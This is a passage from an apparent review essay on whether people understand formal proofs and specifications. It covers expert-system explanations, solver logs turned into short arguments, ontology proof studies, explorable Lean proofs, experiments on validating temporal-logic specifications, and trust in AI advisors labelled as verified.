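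The case for proof length is weakest on simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three ways to measure the simplicity of an explanation: the number of things it refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. Work on compact proofs uses a fourth, computing time. These measures can give opposite results. A program that tries all 16.8 million lists of four numbers can be described in a few lines, but it produces the longest proof in the study.

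The part of a compact proof that a person has to read tends to grow as the computer's part shrinks. Brute force needs almost no argument, the cubic proof needs a theorem about weighted averages, and the sub-cubic proofs need several further tricks. Even the shortest useful proofs contain about two million operations that nobody will read.

The strength of the bound is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because a reader can learn the same things about a network from two proofs with very different bounds. Gross and colleagues used two strategies that simplified the same part of the network in the same way, with about the same number of operations and the same number of unexplained dimensions. The strategies differed only in the algebra used to limit the leftover error, but one guaranteed an accuracy of at least 63% and the other 0.0003%.

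A proof can also be short because it doesn't depend on how the network works, like the one-line proof for an output layer that caps the robot's speed. Comparing proof lengths is informative only when the claims are equally demanding and can't be settled without looking inside the network.

Proof length therefore seems more useful for finding gaps in an explanation than for ranking explanations by how well people understand them. Wu and colleagues found that half their networks didn't fit their account, which is a substantial result. But Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, and they measured understanding by counting parameters, not by asking readers to predict what a network would do.

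How easy a short proof is to follow also depends on what the reader already knows. In the study of rearrangements, symmetry reduces the number of runs needed to check the idealised network from 14,400 to one. A mathematician who knows group theory may find this illuminating, but other readers would probably find the 14,400 runs easier to follow.

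## Turning a machine's proof into steps a person can follow

One can rewrite an existing proof for the people who need to read it, rather than look for a shorter one. Developers of expert systems took up this problem in the 1970s. An expert system draws conclusions by applying if-then rules collected from specialists, so a list of the rules it applied is already a kind of proof that its conclusion follows from them.

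### Rule traces in expert systems

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on treating serious bacterial infections. When it asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules behind it. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions.

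Most of MYCIN's rules only made a conclusion more or less likely, so its traces were looser than a mathematical proof, but what made them unsatisfying was that they left out the reasons for the rules. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls joining the project in January 1975 and writing an essay that April about why one simple rule was so hard to understand. The rule forbade giving the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under seven. A trace could cite the rule but not explain that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. A doctor who knows this can judge when to break the rule, for instance if a child might die without the drug.

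Clancey later tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a program called GUIDON, and met the same problem on a larger scale. Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* identifies three kinds of knowledge that the rules depended on but left out: how the medical concepts fit together (structure), why the program considers things in a certain order (strategy), and why a rule is true (support). For example, one rule linked alcoholism to particular causes of meningitis, but first checked that the patient was over 17. The age check only kept MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, yet the trace listed both conditions as if they were the same kind of reason.

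Clancey's next system, NEOMYCIN, stated the strategy separately, in general rules such as considering broad classes of disease before specific ones, so it could explain why it asked each question when it did. William Swartout's XPLAIN, from 1983, supplied the missing support. It used medical facts and general principles of treatment to write a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, and it recorded how it had derived each part of that program. If a doctor asked why the program needed a patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could answer that high calcium and digitalis can both disturb the heart's rhythm, so a patient with high calcium needs a lower dose.

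XPLAIN in effect added a second proof, which derived the program's rules from medical facts. The facts could still be wrong. By 1993, Clancey regarded explanations of rules as "post-hoc design rationales". They help people to understand why someone wrote a rule and to improve it, but they don't prove that the rule is correct.

### From a solver's log to a short argument

MYCIN's rules at least used terms that doctors knew, whereas a constraint solver, a program used to draw up timetables and production schedules, often reasons in terms its users have never seen. It receives variables, their possible values and the constraints on them, and searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If none exist, some solvers write a proof log that a checker can verify. In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) convert this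 log into an argument for the person who wrote the constraints.

Their example is a small scheduling puzzle with four tasks:

- Machine 1 has to do task a, which takes 3 hours, and task c, which takes 4.
- Machine 2 has to do task b, which takes 4 hours, and task d, which takes 5.
- Task a must finish before b starts, and c must finish before d starts.
- Each machine does one task at a time, and every task must start between hour 0 and hour 6.

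No schedule meets these conditions. The solver in the example can't handle "one task at a time" directly, so the modelling software adds an auxiliary variable x, which is true if a runs before c, and a similar one for machine 2. The resulting log has 14 lines. One of them, in words, is "x is true, or a starts at hour 4 or later, or c starts before hour 0".

The conversion has five stages:

1. Remove every line that derives something about an auxiliary variable, and give its reasons to the later lines that used it.
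2. Replace the solver's translated constraints with the ones the user wrote.
3. Discard lines that nothing later depends on.
4. Remove lines that link several variables, again passing on their reasons, so that each remaining line narrows the possible values of one variable.
5. Find a smallest set of reasons for each remaining line, and discard any lines that are no longer needed.

The first four stages reduce the log to five lines, and the last reduces it to three:

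- Task b must start by hour 6 and a takes 3 hours, so a must start by hour 3.
- Task c takes 4 hours, so it can't finish before a starts. It must therefore come after a, and can't start before hour 3.
- Task d then can't start before hour 7, which is too late.

A planner can see from this argument that the obstacle would disappear if tasks could start as late as hour 7. There would then be a schedule that works: a at hour 0, b and c at hour 3, and d at hour 7. Buying another machine 2 wouldn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on b and d competing for machine 2.

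Another machine 1 wouldn't help, though the planner might conclude that it would. Task b can't start before hour 3 and d can't start before hour 4, so whichever goes first on machine 2 delays the other until at least hour 7. The schedule is impossible for two separate reasons, much as a decision can have several sufficient reasons, and the shortest argument gives only one of the two.

Bleukx and colleagues tested the method on 100 scheduling problems, 100 Sudokus with a wrong entry, and 102 example problems into which they had introduced an error. They compared it with a 2023 method that builds an explanation without a log, by calling a solver repeatedly. Each cell of the table gives the average number of steps, then the average number of the user's constraints in the hardest step.

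| Method | Scheduling | Sudoku | Examples with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 method | 2.1, 1.0 | 37.2, 1.2 | 7.3, 1.4 |
| Converted log without stage 5 | 24.3, 2.7 | 85.9, 7.5 | 11.5, 3.5 |
| With stage 5, using only reasons in the log | 2.5, 1.0 | 82.0, 4.2 | 8.6, 2.1 |
| With stage 5, using any constraint or earlier result | 2.2, 1.0 | 62.6, 3.4 | 8.6, 2.0 |

Without stage 5, the conversion was about 100 times faster than the 2023 method on the scheduling problems and Sudokus. Even the slowest version was at least ten times faster. The 2023 method ran out of time or memory on 29 of the 102 examples, so the last column covers only the other 73. The new method is clearly the better choice for larger problems, but its Sudoku explanations are much longer.

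Bleukx and colleagues counted steps and constraints but did not test the explanations on people. These counts can be misleading. A rule that a machine does one task at a time counts as a single constraint however many tasks it covers, so a step that uses only this rule may still take a person some time to work out.

### Proofs about ontologies

Researchers who study ontologies have done more to test proofs on readers. In computing, an *ontology* is a formal vocabulary with logical axioms that relate its terms. Programs called reasoners derive consequences from the axioms, some of them surprising. In one medical example, the axioms implied that an amputation of a finger was an amputation of the whole hand.

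The usual way to explain such a result is a *justification*, a set of axioms that implies the result and from which nobody can remove an axiom without losing it. Suppose a university's ontology contains three axioms:

1. Every committee has a chair.
2. Anyone who chairs a committee is both an employee and an outside expert.
3. No employee is an outside expert.

It follows that there are no committees, and the three axioms are the justification. A proof adds an intermediate step. The first two axioms imply that every committee has a chair who is both an employee and an outside expert, which the third axiom rules out. This step makes it easier to see why the first axiom is needed, because without it a committee with no chair would satisfy the other two.

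*The Shape of EL Proofs* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2025) uses several measures of how demanding such a proof is. The table gives four of them for the committee example.

| Measure | Axioms and conclusion only | With the step in between | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: number of statements | 4 | 5 | Time needed to read everything |
| Depth: steps on the longest path from an axiom to the conclusion | 1 | 2 | Time needed to follow one suspicious branch |
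| Cutwidth: most links that cross any gap between lines, in the best order | 3 | 2 | Results to keep in mind at once |
| Bushiness: statements per level | 2 | 1.7 | Distance from a single chain of reasoning |

The extra step makes the proof longer and deeper but leaves the reader with less to remember at any point. A fifth measure estimates the difficulty of each step from its logical form. The measures can rank proofs differently, so which proof is best depends on what a reader finds hard.

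The difficulty of finding the best proof also depends on how "best" is measured. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*, assume that a reasoner has already supplied the possible steps and study how to choose among them. If a proof can derive a statement once and reuse it, deciding whether there is a proof of at most a given size is NP-complete, like the 3-SAT puzzles. The choice is hard because a long derivation may be worthwhile only if many later steps use its result. A tree-shaped proof repeats a derivation every time it needs the result, so the smallest proof of a statement always contains the smallest proofs of its premises. A method similar to the one that finds shortest routes on a map can then find it quickly. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive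 Quality Measures*, show that the same kind of method can minimise depth. In more expressive ontology languages, the number of possible steps can grow exponentially, which makes the search much harder.

Another way to shorten a proof is to leave out what the reader already knows. *Evonne* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2022), a program for exploring proofs, lets users list the terms they know and hides the derivation of any statement that contains only those terms. In a test on 2,000 consequences of the medical ontology SNOMED CT, with vocabularies such as one for family doctors, this shortened 770 of the proofs. In 91 of these, only the conclusion was left. The method assumes that someone who knows the terms also knows how they are related, which the amputation example makes doubtful.

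### What readers made of the ontology proofs

*In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports four studies of how people understand such proofs. The first, with 16 students who knew some logic, compared short and long proofs, each shown as text and as a tree. The students rated the short proofs easier in both formats. But some spotted the faulty axiom from general knowledge, without needing the proof.

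The next two studies therefore used invented words. *In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". In a study of 101 people, scores on a general reasoning test explained 30% of the variation in performance on logical tasks, some of which involved proofs. The researchers then showed 173 people proofs as texts and as trees, each in a fixed version and a version that readers could open step by step. People tended to rank the trees as easier to understand, but neither the format nor the interactive features measurably changed how many questions they answered correctly.

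This is weak evidence that format doesn't matter, because the questions were so hard that people scored only 2.4 out of 12 on average. A final study of 108 people used simpler proofs, with letters instead of invented words, and again found no advantage for either format, with an average score of 2.3 out of 6. Alrabbaa and colleagues suspect that many of the paid online participants hurried. None of the four studies compared a proof with a bare justification, although the researchers expected a larger effect there, so it remains unclear how much the intermediate steps help people, if at all.

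Specialists disagree about proofs too. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022), ten people who often work with these logics compared several kinds of proof. An elimination proof removes a term at each step until only the terms in the conclusion remain, which hides detail. More detailed proofs of the same consequences were 90% larger on average, but their steps were 10% less complex. In one comparison of the two kinds, six people found the elimination proof easier, one preferred the detailed proof and three saw no difference. Some participants agreed that a long proof with simple steps is generally easier than a short one with intricate steps. Others firmly disagreed, saying that a short proof gives a better overview.

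### Explorable proofs

Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026), in *Explorable Proofs*, found a clearer benefit when readers could try a proof out on examples. One of their theorems is that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is a perfect square for every whole number n. The written proof multiplies the outer terms to get p = n(n + 3) and the inner terms to get p + 2, so the expression is

p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)²

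In the interface, a reader picks a value for n and sees each step worked out for that value. If n is 1, then p is 4, and the last step becomes 4 × 6 + 1 = 25 = 5². A reader can also click on p to see where it comes from and which later steps use it.

These features rely on a second version of the proof, in Lean. An AI agent writes it and is instructed to follow the order of the written proof and name each intermediate claim. A language model then links the claims to the written steps. When the reader picks a number, the system substitutes it into the Lean proof and copies the resulting values into sentence templates. Readers can also pick a number that breaks the theorem's assumptions. For example, one theorem is that x² − 1 is never prime if x is greater than 2. If the reader chooses x = 2, the result is 3, which is prime, and the interface marks the steps that fail.

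In the study, sixteen computer science students each spent 15 minutes on one pair of theorems with the explorable version of the proofs, and 15 minutes on another pair with ordinary written proofs and Google's chatbot Gemini. They then answered questions from memory. An instructor compared their descriptions of the proofs without knowing which tool they had used for each.

| Result | Explorable proofs | Written proofs and chatbot |
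|---|---|---|
| Instructor's preferred description, first pair of theorems | 77.5% of comparisons | 22.5% |
| Instructor's preferred description, second pair | 90% of comparisons | 10% |
| Average score on other questions, out of 3 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Steps placed correctly in a scrambled proof | 59% | 64% |
| Students who preferred the tool | 13 | 3 |

The difference on the scrambled proofs could easily be due to chance, but the others are substantial. One question asked how to generalise the theorem about perfect squares, which is close to the test Gijsbers suggested for the pairing proof. A typical-scoring student who used the explorable version answered that one can change the spacing between the numbers and adjust the added constant. This is correct. For example, 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 121 = 11². A typical student in the chatbot condition saw that the two products must differ by a constant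 but still added 1.

The study doesn't show that the Lean proof caused the improvement. Students tried an average of 10.8 examples in the explorable version but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions, so the main advantage may have been speed. Gemini's answers had been correct in pilot tests, which suggests that an equally fast tool without a formal proof might have done as well. Kambhamettu and colleagues reply that the Lean proof made the examples quick to produce. That may be true of their design, but a simple calculator could also work out p for a given n. The novelty of the interface may have helped too. The study also didn't test what students remembered later.

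### Systems that are partly or wholly learned

Outside mathematics, the reader may need to follow an argument that is only partly formal. Engineers often present the case for a system's safety as an *assurance case*, an argument in which each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence. In *Isabelle/SACM* (2019), Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues describe how to write assurance cases inside the proof assistant Isabelle. Claims in ordinary language can cite theorems that Isabelle has checked, alongside evidence such as test reports and expert reviews. A manager can follow the claims without reading the proofs, which are available for a specialist to inspect. Isabelle can confirm that a cited theorem has been proved, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem supports the claim that cites it.

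Some hybrid systems pair a language model with a formal checker. One example, mentioned by Kambhamettu and colleagues, is VeriPlan, which translates plans from ordinary language into temporal logic so that a model checker can test them. Its users work with everyday plans, so the quantities in the formal version correspond to things they know, such as tasks and times.

A trained network has no such vocabulary between its input and its output. In the certificate for the workshop robot's speed limit, the engineer knows about the distance d and the speed v, but a and b, the outputs of the network's two units, are in effect auxiliary variables. Every inequality that the certificate combines contains a or b. If the five-stage conversion removed these variables, it would leave a single step, which is valid but explains nothing: the network's weights and the range of d imply that v is at most 1.2.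 Bleukx and colleagues mention that a log could collapse into one step in this way, but consider it unlikely for problems that people have written. It would probably be normal for networks, unless interpretability research can first give the units meanings that people recognise.

### Keeping the prose tied to the proof

A language model can turn almost any formal proof into fluent prose, but the checker has accepted only the formal proof. The prose may contain a false step or leave out an assumption. For example, "The robot can always stop in time" is a natural summary of the proof about the shielded robot, but it omits the assumption that the person stands still.

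A mismatch between the written proof and the formal one can be hard to notice even when both are correct. Kambhamettu and colleagues tried their method on the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. The written proof factors the expression into (n − 1)(n + 1), while the AI agent's Lean proof substitutes n = 2k + 1. Suppose the written proof had claimed that 4 divides both factors. This is false for n = 3, where the factors are 2 and 4. Lean would still have accepted the formal proof, which never uses the claim. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that the formal proof may give such errors "unwarranted credibility".

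The safest way to avoid this is to produce the prose by fixed rules. Programs that put ontologies into words use a set pattern for each type of axiom, such as "Every A has an r". The patterns are few enough for a person to check once, and after that every sentence will match its axiom. The text tends to be repetitive, and readers can still misunderstand an accurate sentence, as they do with specifications. Verbose Lean and Waterproof, two tools for teaching mathematics, work in the opposite direction. Students write in a restricted language that resembles an ordinary written proof, and the proof assistant checks that text directly, so no separate translation can introduce errors.

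Explorable proofs allow freer prose but limit how much the language model contributes. The numbers in the worked examples come from Lean, so the model can't miscalculate them, although it can put them in the wrong place. The links between steps are less reliable. In one of the study's proofs, the system recovered 19 of the 22 dependencies. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that teachers check the critical proofs in a course before students see them.

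A second model could also translate each sentence back into Lean without seeing the original Lean statement, and one could then try to prove in Lean that the two statements are equivalent. This would catch the false claim about the factors, because no step of the Lean proof would match it. It would also catch a missing assumption if the assumption changes what the statement means. But the second model might correct a careless sentence while translating it, or misread it in the same way as the first, so a match would be good evidence that the prose is correct, but not proof.

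## How people respond to specifications and proofs

A reader with an accurate translation of a specification still has to decide whether the specification matches what people want. Engineers call this *validation* and distinguish it from *verification*, which establishes that a system meets its specification. A proof can handle verification, but validation needs human judgement, and if people get it wrong, the proof guarantees only that the system meets the wrong specification.

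### Judging the rules for a robot

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can validate specifications written in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and measured quantities to operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, G[0,60](v ≤ 1.2) means that a robot's speed stays at or below 1.2 throughout the first 60 seconds.

Participants saw the map of a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification for the blue team's movements. Blue wins by bringing a flag home while avoiding the red robots, which never move. A specification is valid if every route it permits leads to a win. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no route could satisfy it, or that it permitted a losing route. Sixty-two people judged 30 cases each and earned money for every correct answer.

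Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

People usually judged a specification valid, even when it permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning route. For example, the workshop robot's speed limit permits both a safe route around a worker and a collision, so a reviewer who pictures only the safe route will approve it.

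Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, which is a reason for caution about studies that only collect opinions. In *SpecSyn* (2026), for example, 17 participants gave machine-written specifications good ratings for capturing what programs do, but the ratings don't show whether the participants understood the specifications correctly.

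The game is artificial, and most participants had no background in formal methods, so the 45% is weak evidence of how trained operators would do with a real robot. It is still a serious problem for the common claim that temporal logic makes systems interpretable to people. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Three cited research on human understanding, none used that research in its method, and none tested the claim on anyone but its authors. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) still calls temporal logic "compact and interpretable", although it adds that writing specifications is error-prone, particularly for non-experts.

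### What experts get wrong

Thirteen of the 62 participants knew formal methods well. Familiarity correlated only modestly with higher scores (0.28), and the 13 were highly confident regardless of whether their answers were correct.

Siu and colleagues also summarise older studies of Z, a notation for specifying software. Vinter and colleagues found in the 1990s that computer scientists trained in Z often reverted to everyday reasoning, especially when a formula referred to familiar things. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and years of experience predicted accuracy best. In a later study, students interpreted 89% of symbols correctly, but only 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations.

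*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people understand linear-time temporal logic, the simpler logic behind the rule about emergency stops. The project began after a speaker at a talk on robot planning explained the logic incorrectly and the audience didn't notice. Greenman and colleagues asked students and 29 researchers to describe formulas in English and to write formulas for English sentences. For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later gave similar tasks to other groups, including specialists at a research symposium. The questions differed between surveys, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

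| Group | Wrong descriptions of formulas | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| Researchers who had met the logic before | 15% | 28% |
| Symposium participants and colleagues | 20% | 34% |
| Engineering students, before a lecture on the logic | 48% | 66% |
| Engineering students, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

In the 2022 study, the most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". The rule that a robot must not move after an emergency stop until someone resets it was

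G(stop → X(¬move W reset))

Without the G, the formula applies only to a stop at the first moment, so a robot could drive off after every later stop and still provably obey it.

Many people also confused the weak "until" (W) with the ordinary one (U), which requires the second event to happen eventually. If the rule used U, a robot that stayed still forever after a stop would break it unless someone eventually pressed reset. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 made such errors when describing formulas.

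### Teaching people to look for failures

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same short title, tested whether people judge specifications better if they have to draw examples. Training that worked would be valuable because, as Nancy Leveson observes in a remark the paper cites, almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from mistakes in carrying them out.

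The experiment used a similar game, and each of the 55 participants judged ten cases. This time they could answer only "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would be right about half the time. A control group answered without having to draw any routes. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". Software told one of these two groups whether its routes obeyed the specification.

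The control group was right 62% of the time, the group that drew routes without feedback 66%, and the group that drew routes with feedback 67%. These differences were not statistically significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. The experiment had a single session and about 15 people per group in the analysis, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even 67% accuracy would be far too low for approving a robot's safety rules.

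The drawings suggest why the exercise didn't help much. When a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were *more* likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They could draw routes that followed the rules and still overlook one that followed them and lost. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught. A verification tool searches for counterexamples in the same way, and Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases or having software show them.

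*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* describes similar software, which keeps several formulas that fit the user's answers so far, then shows the user a run on which two of them disagree. The user of a delivery robot might accept a run in which the robot picks up an object and then delivers it, but reject one in which it picks up twice before delivering. The user never has to read a formula. The method assumes that users judge each run correctly, and its developers have not yet tested it with people.

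Some evidence suggests that they could. At the symposium, participants got 8% of answers wrong when they judged whether a single run satisfied a formula, compared with 34% when they wrote formulas. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic also managed a simpler task, matching formal queries about a simulated driver's behaviour with descriptions in plain English by choosing from four options. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the constraints in a query. These successes don't conflict with the capture-the-flag results, because recognising a description is much easier than foreseeing everything a set of rules permits.

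Regular practice might help too. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, present an online tutor in which each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception. If a learner keeps forgetting "always", the tutor explains the mistake and sets more questions about it. By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. Their answers show which mistakes are common, but not whether the tutor helps people stop making them.

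### Being told about a proof

People who can't judge a specification might still be reassured to hear that a system has been proved to meet it. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested this with 520 people recruited online in Germany. Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it a financial advisor should invest for them. (The paper's abstract gives the sum as €10,000, which must be a slip, since the typical investment was at least €50,000.)

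Each person met one of four advisors. Three were versions of an AI system called FinBot: one with no label, one certified by the well-known German testing organisation TÜV, and one described as mathematically verified. The fourth was a certified human advisor.

| Advisor | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Sense of understanding the advisor, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
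| AI, no label | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The labels did not significantly affect trust in the AI advisor, mistrust of it or how dependable it seemed. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified advisor than with the other two AI versions, but this could easily be due to chance. Many people chose round sums, so the median can change a lot if only a few people choose a different sum. The averages differed much less, and slightly more people refused to invest anything with the verified advisor (7.5%) than with the unlabelled one (5.4%).

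Labelling the AI as verified did make people more convinced that they knew how it worked and what its limits were. Tausch and colleagues regard this as a benefit, but they didn't test whether these people understood the AI any better. They were told that a computer had checked the results, but not how FinBot chose investments, so the label may have given them a false sense of understanding.

News of the outcome had a far larger effect. Half of the participants learned that their advisor had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half learned that it had lost 3% a year. Average ratings of its dependability were 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. Trust also differed by 1.25 standard deviations, even though the text partly attributed the result to the market. A proof that an advisor respects its clients' attitude to risk does not guarantee profits, so a loss is no evidence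 against the proof, but most participants seem to have judged the advisor by its luck.

No real money was at stake, and the explanation of formal verification was short. It also warned that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes in FinBot's work, which may have weakened the effect. The experiment therefore shows that a brief label has little effect on lay users, but a fuller explanation might have more. Tausch and colleagues are planning a new study with a fuller explanation and incentives that simulate real stakes.

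### Why labels have mixed effects

Other studies of labels disagree, according to the review by Tausch and colleagues. Seals on shopping websites increased trust in a 2016 study but not in one from 2008. In 2024 Wischnewski and colleagues found that neither certification labels for AI nor a seal guaranteeing a mathematical proof had an effect on trust. One proposed reason is that a seal increases trust only in products people would otherwise doubt.

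People do value such assurances when researchers ask about them directly. In the 2024 study, participants considered formal verification more important than seals for transparency or training data. Carreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, likewise conclude from studies with 15 and then 200 people that users find formal verification desirable. This is compatible with the robo-advisor results, because people can value a proof and still give it little attention when they decide how much money to invest.

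People can also read too much into a label. A 1999 study found that a seal covering websites' business and security practices raised customers' expectations of the *products*. Similarly, a visitor to the workshop might take "verified robot" to mean that the robot will always stop for people, when the proof, though valid, covers only its speed limit.

Proofs may reassure people more when they can see what was checked. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and checks them. When the system marked a whole proof as verified, students who doubted the proof did not immediately become more confident. Their confidence rose substantially as they confirmed that each translated step matched what they had meant. This makes sense, because a mark on the whole proof doesn't help a student who suspects that the system checked something else.

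People may not use a checker even when they have one. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) studied students who used ChatGPT with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Two students said they trusted ChatGPT because Dafny let them verify its suggestions. A third, who was tired and got code quickly, "strongly trusted" it. Some students remained sceptical of correct code because they didn't fully understand it.

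### Explanations that convince too well

People can be persuaded by a good explanation of a wrong answer, whereas a sound checker rejects a bad proof however well someone presents it. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, report earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The OpenAI experiment with "sneaky" solutions found a similar danger in models trained to be convincing.

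The false report that the faulty workshop controller levels off beyond 3 metres could mislead a technician. It is short, agrees with all five tests, and would probably leave the technician feeling better informed than if they were told only that the robot is safe.

The research that Felder and colleagues review also suggests remedies. Giving sources can help people rely on advice when it is right and not when it is wrong, and people rely less on bad advice when engaging with the evidence takes less effort. For the technician, a source could be a record of the robot's actual speeds. A tool that calculated the speed at any distance would be even easier to use, since typing in "4" would show the error at once. Explorable proofs make examples similarly easy to try, though the study of them tested how well students understood true theorems, not whether they could spot false ones.

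The effort of reviewing affects professionals too. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, nearly all of them professionals, about the plans that coding agents write before changing a program. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or inspect the code later. One was so used to confirmation requests that the review had become "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

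Felder and colleagues then built a review tool that sets out a plan's assumptions and lets developers challenge or edit parts of it. In a comparison with ordinary planning tools, 16 developers used it to make more changes to what the software should do and how to verify it. They felt more in control but took longer. The overconfident experts in the capture-the-flag study are a reason not to infer from this feeling of control that the developers also accepted fewer bad plans.

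### The missing experiment

There is fairly good evidence that lay users have difficulty reading specifications, and some evidence that briefly mentioning a proof barely affects their trust. The evidence about engineers mostly concerns code and plans, and suggests that they often approve work without examining it closely. Formal-methods experts read and write specifications better than novices but still make many mistakes. None of the experiments tested whether experts rely more sensibly on a proved system than other people do, for instance by noticing what the proof leaves out.

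There also seems to be no experiment that shows people different proofs of the same true guarantee and then measures how well they can predict the system's behaviour. The studies of ontology proofs varied the presentation but tested people on logic, not a machine's behaviour. The capture-the-flag studies asked people to predict behaviour but showed them no proofs, and the robo-advisor study mentioned a proof without showing it.

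A small version of the experiment could use the first workshop controller. All participants would learn that its speed never exceeds 1.2 metres per second between 0 and 5 metres. One group would also learn that a proof exists, but would not see it. Other groups would each see the brute-force proof with its 5,001 speeds, the proof by cases, or the certificate made of multipliers. A further group would see no proof, but would get the explanation that the second unit cancels the growth of the first. This would help separate the effect of a proof from the effect of the explanation in it. Everyone would have the same amount of time.

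The researchers would then ask questions that the guarantee alone doesn't answer:

- How fast does the robot go at 4 metres? (1 metre per second.)
- Would it still obey the rule if the limit were 0.9? (No, it would break it beyond 2.8 metres.)
- What if the second unit switched on at 4 metres instead of 3? (The speed would rise to 1.5 and break the limit.)
- Does the proof protect someone whom the sensor misses? (No.)

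Participants would also state how confident they were in each answer, to show whether any of the proofs made people more confident without making them more accurate. The study would need separate samples of lay users, engineers and formal-methods experts, because a proof that helps an engineer could easily confuse a lay user.

If the philosophers' accounts of explanation are right, the proof by cases should lead to better predictions than the table of speeds, at least on the question about moving the second unit. If it didn't, the difference between proofs that explain a result and proofs that only establish it would matter much less to people who use machines than to mathematicians.
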